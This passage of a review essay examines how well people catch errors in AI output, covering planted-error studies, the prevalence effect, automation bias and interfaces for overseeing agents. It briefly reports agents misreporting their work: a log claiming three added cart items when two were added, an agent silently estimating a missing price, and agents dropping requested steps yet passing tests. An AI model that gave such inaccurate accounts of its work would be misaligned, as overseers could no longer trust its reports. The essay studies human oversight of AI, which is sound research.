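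Omissions are a separate problem because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions.

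Errors in edited documents are easier to catch than the legal argument implies. The treasurer still has her original ledger, so she can find a dropped entry by comparing the number of entries or the totals. She would be in the lawyer's position if she had asked for a summary of the year's financial risks and the system had left one out.

### The four studies compared

| Study | Reviewers and task | Share of outputs that were wrong | Silent errors caught | False alarms |
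|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers checking an agent's code | One third silently, one third visibly | 39% | Not reported |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers judging assertions | 50% | 49% | 26% |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience judging AI scores | About 25% | 44% | 10% |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians editing draft messages | 22% | 25–35% | Not comparable, since edits to correct drafts may be stylistic |

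The programmers who judged assertions have the highest catch rate, partly because they rejected so many of them. Someone who rejected items at random would have the same catch rate and false alarm rate, so the difference between the two is a rough measure of how well people tell correct items from incorrect ones. The difference is 23 points for these programmers and 34 points for the video experts.

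Catch rates also depend heavily on which errors the researchers choose. In the coding-agent experiment, 9 of 12 participants resolved the billing defect, but only 1 of 12 resolved a defect in a timetable task, where the code treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. The catch rate was 63% for the two easiest of the six defects and 17% for the two hardest. Kaufman and Murali showed programmers an assertion that fails only when a list contains the same item twice, and just 10% of those who saw it realised that it was wrong.

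### Believing that one could prove it

People may also be wrong about whether they could verify an answer. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each time, the participants solved four mathematical problems and could use ChatGPT. They also said whether they thought their solutions were correct and whether they could prove it.

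The hardest problem was to maximise profit under several constraints. In the last survey, 93.8% believed their solution was correct and 80.0% said they could prove it, but only 47.8% of the answers were right. (One of the paper's tables gives 13.0% instead, but the count of 11 correct answers out of 23 supports the higher figure.)

The 46-point gap is less reliable than it looks because the percentages describe different groups. In a sample of 23, 93.8% can only mean 15 out of 16 people, so several participants who gave an answer did not rate it. Only 11 answers were correct, so at least 4 of the 15 confident participants were wrong. That is clear overconfidence, and the number could be as high as 12.

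In the first survey, 63.6% believed their solution to this problem was correct, and 50.0% of the answers were right. Confidence later rose by 30 points while accuracy stayed about the same. The samples were small and included different people each time, so the rise may not mean that any individual became more confident. Hümmer and colleagues planted no errors and did not ask anyone to produce the proof. Their study adds evidence about misplaced confidence, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

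### Does expertise help?

In the coding-agent experiment, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six participants rated themselves as beginners and seven as advanced. Resolving a defect also required both noticing and fixing it. If the four defects that people noticed but didn't fix were mostly in beginners' tasks, the groups would differ much less in how often they noticed defects.

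Kaufman and Murali had more than twice as many participants and found no evidence that programming experience or Python skill predicted accuracy. The two results may be compatible, because judging a single line takes less skill than devising a test and fixing a program. Neither study found that people who used AI tools more were better at catching errors, so these results don't support assigning review to a company's most enthusiastic AI users.

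Knowledge of the subject probably matters more than general seniority. One biology video in the EduPanel study said that DNA is copied at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored the video on their own, though one noted that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts had experience in teaching, but not necessarily in biology. The AI system flagged the mistake.

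*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which contained an error that nobody had planted. The draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to establish a pattern, but the case fits the idea that reviewers need to know what should have happened. The audit also found six omissions. When the physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so some omissions that an audit attributes to AI may be normal practice.

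### From the laboratory to the ledger

Programmers can test code by running it. A participant who suspected the refund code could enter a refund and see the wrong balance within seconds. Spreadsheet users can likewise change an input and see whether a formula responds correctly, but a contract clause can't be tested this way. This may be why the physicians had the lowest catch rate in the table, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

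Access to the source can make up for some of this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects published rates at which people detected errors in comparable tasks. The rates range from about 25% to 92% and are higher on easier tasks. Physicians who reviewed notes without the source caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The treasurer has the original ledger and the exchange rate, so her task should be at the easier end if she uses them.

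None of the participants faced consequences from the results. One programmer described the tasks as low stakes and said they would have checked more if the work had been serious. A treasurer who signs the accounts has more reason to look closely. But she also has other work to do, and no one is recording her eye movements, so it is hard to say whether laboratory catch rates underestimate or overestimate hers.

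Planted errors also tend to be more isolated than real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI reviewers on clinical notes with one planted error each, and then on notes from commercial AI products. For one method, detection rose from about 25% to 52%, but false alarms also rose from 3% to 22%, because the commercial notes had gaps in many places. Human reviewers may react differently, but the result suggests that a catch rate measured on planted errors may not hold for ordinary work.

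The largest difference is how common the errors are. In all four studies, at least a fifth of the material was wrong. Suppose only one ledger in 50 is wrong, and the treasurer reviews 1,000 ledgers with the video experts' catch and false alarm rates. She catches about 9 of the 20 wrong ledgers and misses 11. She also rejects 98 correct ones, so only about one in twelve of her rejections is justified, compared with nearly three in five in the experiment. Even this assumes that she checks just as carefully when 49 ledgers in 50 are correct.

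## Why do careful reviewers miss rare errors?

If one ledger in fifty is wrong, the treasurer spends nearly all her checking time on ledgers that contain no errors. Psychologists have studied this situation for decades, mostly with people who search pictures or supervise machines. Their work and some newer experiments on AI advice suggest several reasons why she might miss a larger share of errors than people do in a laboratory, even if she checks carefully.

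### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated images of airport baggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

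Trained professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the ordinary work. The cases were the same, so harder images can't explain the difference, but the radiologists may have looked more closely when they knew they were in a study.

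*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells, called blasts, in pictures of white blood cells. When one picture in ten showed a blast, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts, even though the researchers had told them the proportion in advance. A majority vote among seven students appeared to miss even more than the average student did, because voting reinforces whatever answer most people give.

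### How much doubt is enough?

Signal detection theory explains how a reviewer can miss more errors without becoming any worse at seeing them. Suppose every ledger leaves the treasurer with some amount of doubt, which she could place on a scale. For correct ledgers, the doubt varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. For wrong ledgers, it varies just as much around a higher average, d′. The two bell curves overlap, since some correct ledgers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If she rejects every ledger that gives her more doubt than a threshold c, then

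miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The distance d′ measures how well she can tell wrong ledgers from correct ones, and c is how much doubt she needs before she objects. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and a share p of the ledgers is wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes with

c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

With a d′ of 2, this gives:

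| Share of ledgers that are wrong | Best threshold | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 83% | 0.2% |

Her ability to tell the ledgers apart is the same in every row. (A d′ of 2 is generous. The group figures in the previous section imply about 1.1 for the people who judged teaching videos and 0.6 for the programmers who judged assertions.)

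Raising the threshold also makes sense if the treasurer only wants to be right as often as possible. When 10% of ledgers are wrong, she misjudges 7% of all ledgers with a threshold of 2.1. With the old threshold of 1, she would misjudge 16%, mostly by rejecting correct ones. But a missed error in the accounts usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look. If it does nine times as much harm, the best threshold at this error rate is 1 again, and a treasurer who has drifted up to 2.1 misses far too many errors.

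Experiments fit this account fairly well. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them but also raise fewer false alarms. If people had only become worse at telling targets from harmless objects, we would not expect their false alarms to fall.

### Moving the threshold

Epping and colleagues tried to reduce misses in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. (Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app.) In every condition, blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and learned after each one whether they had been right. Blasts made up 20% of these feedback images for some users and 50% for others.

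When blasts made up 20% of the feedback pictures, individual users missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which is consistent with a shift in their threshold for calling a cell a blast. It is slightly unclear whether the balanced feedback itself caused the change, because feedback pictures were a third of the total, and balancing them also raised the share of blasts among all the pictures a user saw from 20% to 30%.

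The best results came from users who estimated the probability that each cell was a blast instead of answering yes or no. The researchers adjusted each person's estimates, averaged those of nine people, and used the pictures with known answers to correct the averages, which were too low.

| Method, with 20% blasts in the feedback | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 35–40% | 10–15% |
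| One person, with adjusted estimates | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no votes | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine adjusted estimates, with a corrected average | About 9% | About 3% |

The users' doubts evidently contained information missing from their yes-or-no answers. But the adjustment made results worse when the researchers applied it to a single person, and a small non-profit doesn't have nine reviewers or a set of ledgers with known errors. The treasurer could still note which entries made her hesitate, instead of only accepting or rejecting the file.

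Changing the threshold helps only with material that a person has looked at. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that, in some eye-tracking studies, more than a third of the cancers radiologists missed were in areas they never looked at. One explanation is that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most of these misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

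For a ledger, stopping early or losing focus is probably a bigger problem than the threshold. Once the treasurer compares €397.50 with the original amount and the exchange rate, she will have little doubt about whether it is right. But after checking 200 entries and finding nothing, she may stop or lose focus before she reaches that one. The threshold matters more for judgement calls, such as whether a pizza receipt belongs under events or staff costs.

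The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but they also increased false alarms.

### Complacency and automation bias

When a machine has done the work, its good record can give reviewers a reason to relax, in addition to the rarity of errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two forms of this. Complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than it needs, and it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is giving too much weight to a decision aid's output. It leads to errors of omission, such as overlooking a dropped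 entry because the software gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as paying out a wrong amount because the system calculated it.

Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. Their review predates language models, but the findings don't depend on how the machine works. The finding about competing tasks is worrying for delegated work because people delegate partly to do something else.

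In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people less attentive. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so he knew each applicant's real test result. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with AI advice that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or nearly always, and told them how accurate the advice was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

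| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better AI paid less attention. They spent much less time on the task than those with the weaker AI, a statistically clear difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in correct decisions (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were, those with the weaker AI did better, with borderline significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

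Recruiters with no AI spent about as long on each application as those with the better AI, so the weaker AI may have made recruiters more attentive, rather than the better AI making them less so. Recruiters in all groups opened about the same number of sections in each application, so those with the weaker AI spent their extra ten seconds reading or thinking, or perhaps puzzling over bad advice.

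Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time without any recruiter, so the people who overruled it lowered accuracy by more than ten points. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time. His first point limits what we can learn about oversight from the experiment. A reviewer improves the result only if she knows or can find out what the system got wrong, and the recruiters had little information about each applicant. The treasurer has the original ledger, so her extra effort should help more than theirs did.

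### When checking doesn't seem worth it

People may also skip checks after weighing the effort against the likely benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Overreliance was higher in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where checking the answer took little effort. It fell when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the largest mazes, it also fell when the AI drew its route on the maze. A list of directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, presumably because following it took as much work as solving the maze.

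The experiment did not test whether people check less when errors seem unlikely, because the AI's accuracy stayed at 80% and participants were never told the rate. The evidence that they do comes mostly from people's own accounts. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others in the same interviews said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the stakes were low. These accounts rely on the memories of 12 people, but they describe choices more than lapses of attention.

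Such choices can be perfectly rational. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a model from the theory of search, in which a wrong draft contains one error and the chance of not having found it shrinks exponentially with time. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs later if nobody finds it. Checking pays only if the AI's error rate q is above

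q† = κ / (c − R)

and the best time to spend on it is then κ ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c is 600 minutes, so q† is about 0.85%. The treasurer's best policy would then be:

| AI's error rate | Checking time per ledger | Miss rate | Undetected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
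| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

The treasurer in the third row misses 85% of errors because that level of checking minimises the total time that she and everyone else will spend, so her miss rate need not mean she is negligent. As the AI improves, she checks less, and the number of errors that get through stays the same until checking is no longer worthwhile.

The calculation works only if she counts all 600 minutes lost to an error and knows the error rate. If 60 of those minutes fall on her and the rest on her board, q† rises to 10%, and she has no selfish reason to check even when one ledger in ten is wrong. If all 600 fall on her but she thinks the error rate is 1% when it is 10%, she checks for less than a minute and misses errors in 8.5% of her ledgers.

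Lijo tested how a false belief about a drafter's error rate affected AI reviewers checking briefs against company filings. When he told them the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. It is not known whether people would react as sharply.

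### Output that looks right

A person who checks only when something seems off needs a cue. When people do the work themselves, a wrong total often comes with other signs of haste, such as a half-finished table or inconsistent formatting. AI systems can produce wrong work that is as fluent and tidy as correct work. In signal detection terms, this moves the bell curves for correct and wrong work closer together. If the distance between them, d′, falls from 2 to 1 while the threshold stays at 1, the miss rate rises from 16% to 50% and the false alarm rate doesn't change.

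A process that looks reasonable can also reassure reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described approving steps and asking for fixes without thinking about the content, as long as the result seemed to work. One interviewee seldom looked closely at a coding agent's work unless something had failed.

The maze studies come close to isolating the effect of a visible cue. Whenever the AI suggested a wrong exit, its route passed through a wall, which was easy to overlook in a large maze. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing the wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People who saw the same kind of wrong route in a single colour did accept some. The group was very small, and the researchers recruited it later than the others. A real system also can't colour its mistakes unless something has already detected them. (The next section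 covers what interfaces can realistically show.)

The direct evidence about polish is weaker. In Anthropic's logs, described earlier, users did slightly less fact-checking in conversations that produced a finished item, but they may have checked elsewhere. A proper test would give reviewers tidy and untidy versions of the same incorrect ledger. None of the experiments described so far did this, so the idea that good formatting hides errors is plausible but largely untested.

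### Do more reliable systems make people less safe?

These explanations all imply that people will miss a larger share of errors as AI systems improve, but it usually doesn't follow that better systems are more dangerous.

Suppose a new model reduces the error rate from 10% to 1%, and the treasurer relaxes so much that her miss rate doubles from 30% to 60%. The undetected error rate still falls by four fifths:

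| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 60% |
| Undetected error rate | 3% | 0.6% |

Even if she stopped checking, only 1% of her ledgers would be wrong. Undetected errors increase only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks, and the miss rate can't exceed 100%. After a tenfold drop in the error rate, undetected errors can increase only if she used to miss fewer than one error in ten. The reviewers in the previous section missed at least half of the errors, so a model that halved the error rate could not have left them with more undetected errors.

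The original baggage experiment had the same result. When half the images contained a target, people missed 7% of the targets, so they overlooked a target in 3.5% of all images. When 1% of the images contained a target, people missed about 30% of the targets but overlooked a target in only 0.3% of all images.

The paradox seems convincing partly because investigators start from failures. Someone who examines only the ledgers that contain errors will find that the treasurer now misses 60% of them instead of 30%. A presentation hosted by NASA makes a similarly conditional claim, that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Both the higher miss rate and the NASA claim can be true of a system that is safer overall.

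Lijo's model contains a small version of the paradox. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, instead of checking for a fixed time, slightly more errors get through as the AI improves. The undetected error rate is 0.60% when the AI gets 30% of drafts wrong and 0.84% when it gets 2% wrong. She is still better off because she also saves a lot of time.

There are more serious ways in which a better system could do more harm. In the example with the new model, undetected errors become five times rarer, so total harm would increase under any of these conditions:

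- **The remaining errors are much worse.** If an undetected error used to cost €100 on average and now costs more than €500, the expected loss goes up. This could happen if the new model stops making small slips but still occasionally pays the wrong organisation.
- **People use it for much more work.** If the treasurer delegates more than five times as many ledgers, more undetected errors reach the board in total. For a fair comparison, she should subtract the mistakes she would have made in those ledgers by hand.
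- **Other safeguards disappear.** Suppose a second person used to review every ledger and missed fewer than one in five of the errors that the treasurer had let through. Fewer than 0.6% of ledgers then reached the board with an error. If the non-profit drops the second review because the new model is so good, it ends up worse off.

Loss of skill affects reviewers more slowly. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said their own coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. A treasurer who hasn't converted a ledger herself for three years may take longer to repair a wrong one, or may no longer recognise an implausible total. In the example, this can't raise the undetected error rate above 1%, but it can make each error harder to correct and leave her unable to do the conversion herself when the system is unavailable. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people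 lose skill in document work.

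## Do step-by-step records, plans and citations help people find errors?

Reviewers miss errors partly because a finished file gives them little information for checking it, so an obvious remedy is to show them more. Many agents already display a trace of their steps. Some ask people to approve a plan before work starts, pause for comments, or attach sources to their claims. In experiments so far, these aids have had clearer effects on how people feel about the work than on how many errors they find.

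The most detailed evidence comes from three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser on someone's behalf and lists its actions beside screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The tasks were web searches and orders, not document edits, but participants, like the treasurer, had to judge work they hadn't done themselves.

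### The price of a family pass

Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, if they went four times a year. The method is simple:

saving = 4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − annual passes

Any mistake in a ticket price counts four times. If the agent is $5 out on the five-year-old's ticket, the saving is $20 out.

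Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was using an estimate because the agent couldn't find the youth price. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Three participants noticed that ticket prices vary by day, and each wanted a different solution: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

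The participants had the agent's full trace, but they found it wordy, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Several looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't on the official website but trusted it anyway. In another task, a pizza order, the log listed three added items when the cart had gained only two, and the participant believed the log.

The study had no group without a trace, so its results don't show whether the trace helped a little or not at all. The trace clearly wasn't enough for the aquarium question.

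### Shorter records

In the second study, participants returned to finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had prepared three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with citations that opened the relevant screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
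|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 7.1 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 9.0 minutes |

The first row corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so each step up is only three judgements. Each design also had its own set of questions, and the checklist's may have been easier. People spent nearly twice as long on wrong answers with the checklist as with the citations, and the extra time may have helped too. The ranking is a reason to test the checklist further, but it is weak evidence that the checklist works better.

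In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and added highlights and links between the two. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new interface and 73% with the plain trace, a difference too small to mean much in a study this size.

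The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so even that small gain did not come from finding more errors. It came from two correct answers that people rejected with the plain trace.

When participants did catch an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the plain trace. That is a useful saving if it is real, but the confidence interval includes no difference. The effect on confidence is more worrying:

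| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| When accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| When accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the plain trace, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the correct ones. A treasurer could use that kind of doubt to decide which ledgers to recheck. With the new interface, the difference disappeared. Each condition had only 11 missed errors, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, so this needs repeating with more people.

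The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. It showed a green tick whenever the agent's trace recorded a requirement as met, even if it wasn't. The researchers designed it this way because an automatic version would probably make the same mistake.

### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

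Comparing an agent's steps with the steps a person would have taken is a fair test of its plan, but it reveals little about how well the agent carried out that plan. Nearly anyone would answer the aquarium question by looking up the pass and ticket prices, multiplying by four and subtracting, and an agent that guesses the youth price follows the same steps as one that finds it.

Suppose 20% of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the correct answers and 85% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a sensible process should lower her estimate of the chance of an error only from 20% to 18%. A sensible process would be strong evidence of a correct answer only if wrong answers usually came with strange-looking steps, which will probably happen less often as agents get better at planning.

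Oddities in an agent's process can still help people find errors. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the question required. Participants also felt lost when a summary showed requirements without the steps behind them. But many checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

### Taking part while the work happens

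Sabouri and colleagues built Pista, a spreadsheet agent that runs as a Microsoft Excel add-in, so that people could oversee each step instead of the finished file. Pista first shows a plan and an editable list of decisions the user may care about, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that later steps depend on. It includes minor operations in the same step so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

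At each pause, Pista shows an explanation, the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask a question or correct only that step. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

Sabouri and colleagues argue that a user who follows an agent's steps as it works can compare each decision with her own expectations, instead of working out the agent's reasoning from the result. She can check one formula rather than the 500 cells it fills. She can also fix a single step without rerunning the job and risking changes to the parts that were right.

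In a test of Pista, 16 people, mostly graduate students, each did one spreadsheet task with it and one with a plain version of the same agent. The plain version made its changes directly and summarised them afterwards.

| | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Average length of a prompt | 13 words | 28 words |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

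The researchers report statistical significance only for the last two of these four differences. With Pista, people wrote shorter instructions and could explain the agent's work in more detail, but the spreadsheets were about equally good. The issue counts total about 34 with Pista and 28 without it, and they include issues that the tool pointed out. Nobody counted all the issues present, so the miss rate is unknown.

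Participants' opinions of Pista were much more positive than these results. They felt more in control and found changes easier to follow, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. Several said they had caught problems they would otherwise have missed. The paper presents these reports as evidence that later review would not have found those errors. That is plausible, but it is based on participants' impressions, because no group of reviewers looked for the same errors in a finished file.

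One participant said they trusted Pista more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". If people trust the system more but the results are hardly better, their trust may have become less well calibrated. Only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas and cell ranges, the feature most useful for checking, while 15 used the branches.

How much Pista could help the treasurer depends on how the agent does the conversion. If it multiplies the whole column by 0.92 with one formula, she can check the formula in seconds, and the agent can't swap two digits in a converted amount. If it types in 400 converted amounts, the incorrect €397.50 is one of 400 values in a single step, and she could easily approve the step without noticing the error.

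### Approving the plan

If the AI pauses at every important step, the treasurer has to stay nearby. Approving a plan in advance interrupts her less, and a bad plan is easy to change before anyone has acted on it.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and execution with 248 people. An agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, carried out six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

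Three of the six plans had a flaw. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, only 3–21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit the plans did not help people tell good ones from bad. Editing slightly improved one flawed plan but lowered the average quality of all three correct ones. In an alarm-setting task that began with a correct plan, the agent succeeded in 89–95% of cases without editing and 75–82% with it.

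Flaws in a plan can be hard to spot. In one currency task, the plan put two transactions into a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always skipped one of them. The task never succeeded when people couldn't edit the plan, and it succeeded 10–13% of the time when they could, although a tutorial had explained the limit of one action per step.

A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. The agent still got 33% of the 717 cases with a top-rated final plan wrong. Nobody could have found those errors by reading the plan, because the agent mostly went wrong by filling in a detail incorrectly or failing to produce a valid action.

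Approving each action helped most with the trip, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people step in raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. He et al. conclude that taking part in the execution brings steadier benefits than editing the plan. But average success across the six errands differed little, at 54% with no involvement, 53% when people approved actions, and 56% when they both edited the plan and approved actions. Taking part also increased the mental load, and the researchers paid people who did both for ten minutes more than the expected half hour.

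### Better plans take longer to read

Perhaps people approve flawed plans because the plans are hard to review. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming or rushing their review of plans. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the code later. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

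Their system, Waypoint, is designed to direct the reviewer's limited attention. A plan starts with what the job includes and excludes, and which files the agent could and couldn't read. It labels each assumption by the evidence behind it and lists the alternatives the agent rejected. Each phase ends with criteria for deciding whether the work is done. Most technical detail is collapsed, and the reviewer can comment on any part.

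Sixteen developers planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the time the agent needed for revisions. Developers used the extra time to make more substantial requests: they asked for tests or other evidence 20 times with Waypoint and six times without it, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times rather than seven. They made no requests in seven of the 32 sessions.

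Fifteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but scores on a short quiz about the plan and the existing code did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan without further changes. Because the researchers planted no errors in the plans, we can't tell whether that willingness was justified.

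Afterwards, agents carried out all 32 plans, and all 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour. So did 16 versions that agents wrote without any plan. But the tests didn't cover everything, and one result passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes.

Felder and colleagues traced specific requests that developers had added to the plans. Agents followed 31 of 33 in Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in ordinary ones. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is rough. Most of the missed requests in the ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or working in small increments. A treasurer who adds "compare the totals at the end" to a plan should therefore check that the agent did it.

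### Prompts that make people think first

Another approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own judgement before showing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people did not prefer the designs that helped them most. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

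Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. The teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' study also gave their own scores first, but still missed more than half of the planted errors.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to document work, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth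 just clicked a button.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the paper recommends this prompt. But the difference was statistically significant only when compared with people who answered the what-if question. It was not significant when compared with people who clicked a button, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add a prompt.

When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the order of the four groups reversed. The assumptions prompt was now associated with roughly half the odds of a correct verdict, compared with no prompt. The task results also reversed, and faulty drafts now appeared easier to judge than correct ones. This might mean that the adjusted analysis swapped the codes for right and wrong verdicts. If so, it would support the prompt quite strongly. As published, the two analyses contradict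 each other, so the study is weak evidence either way.

### Citations and marked changes

The aids discussed so far mostly describe the agent's work, whereas a citation or a marked change points the reviewer to something she can check herself. If a contract summary says that either party can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, a link to the clause lets her confirm this without searching 40 pages. Easier checking also reduced overreliance in maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

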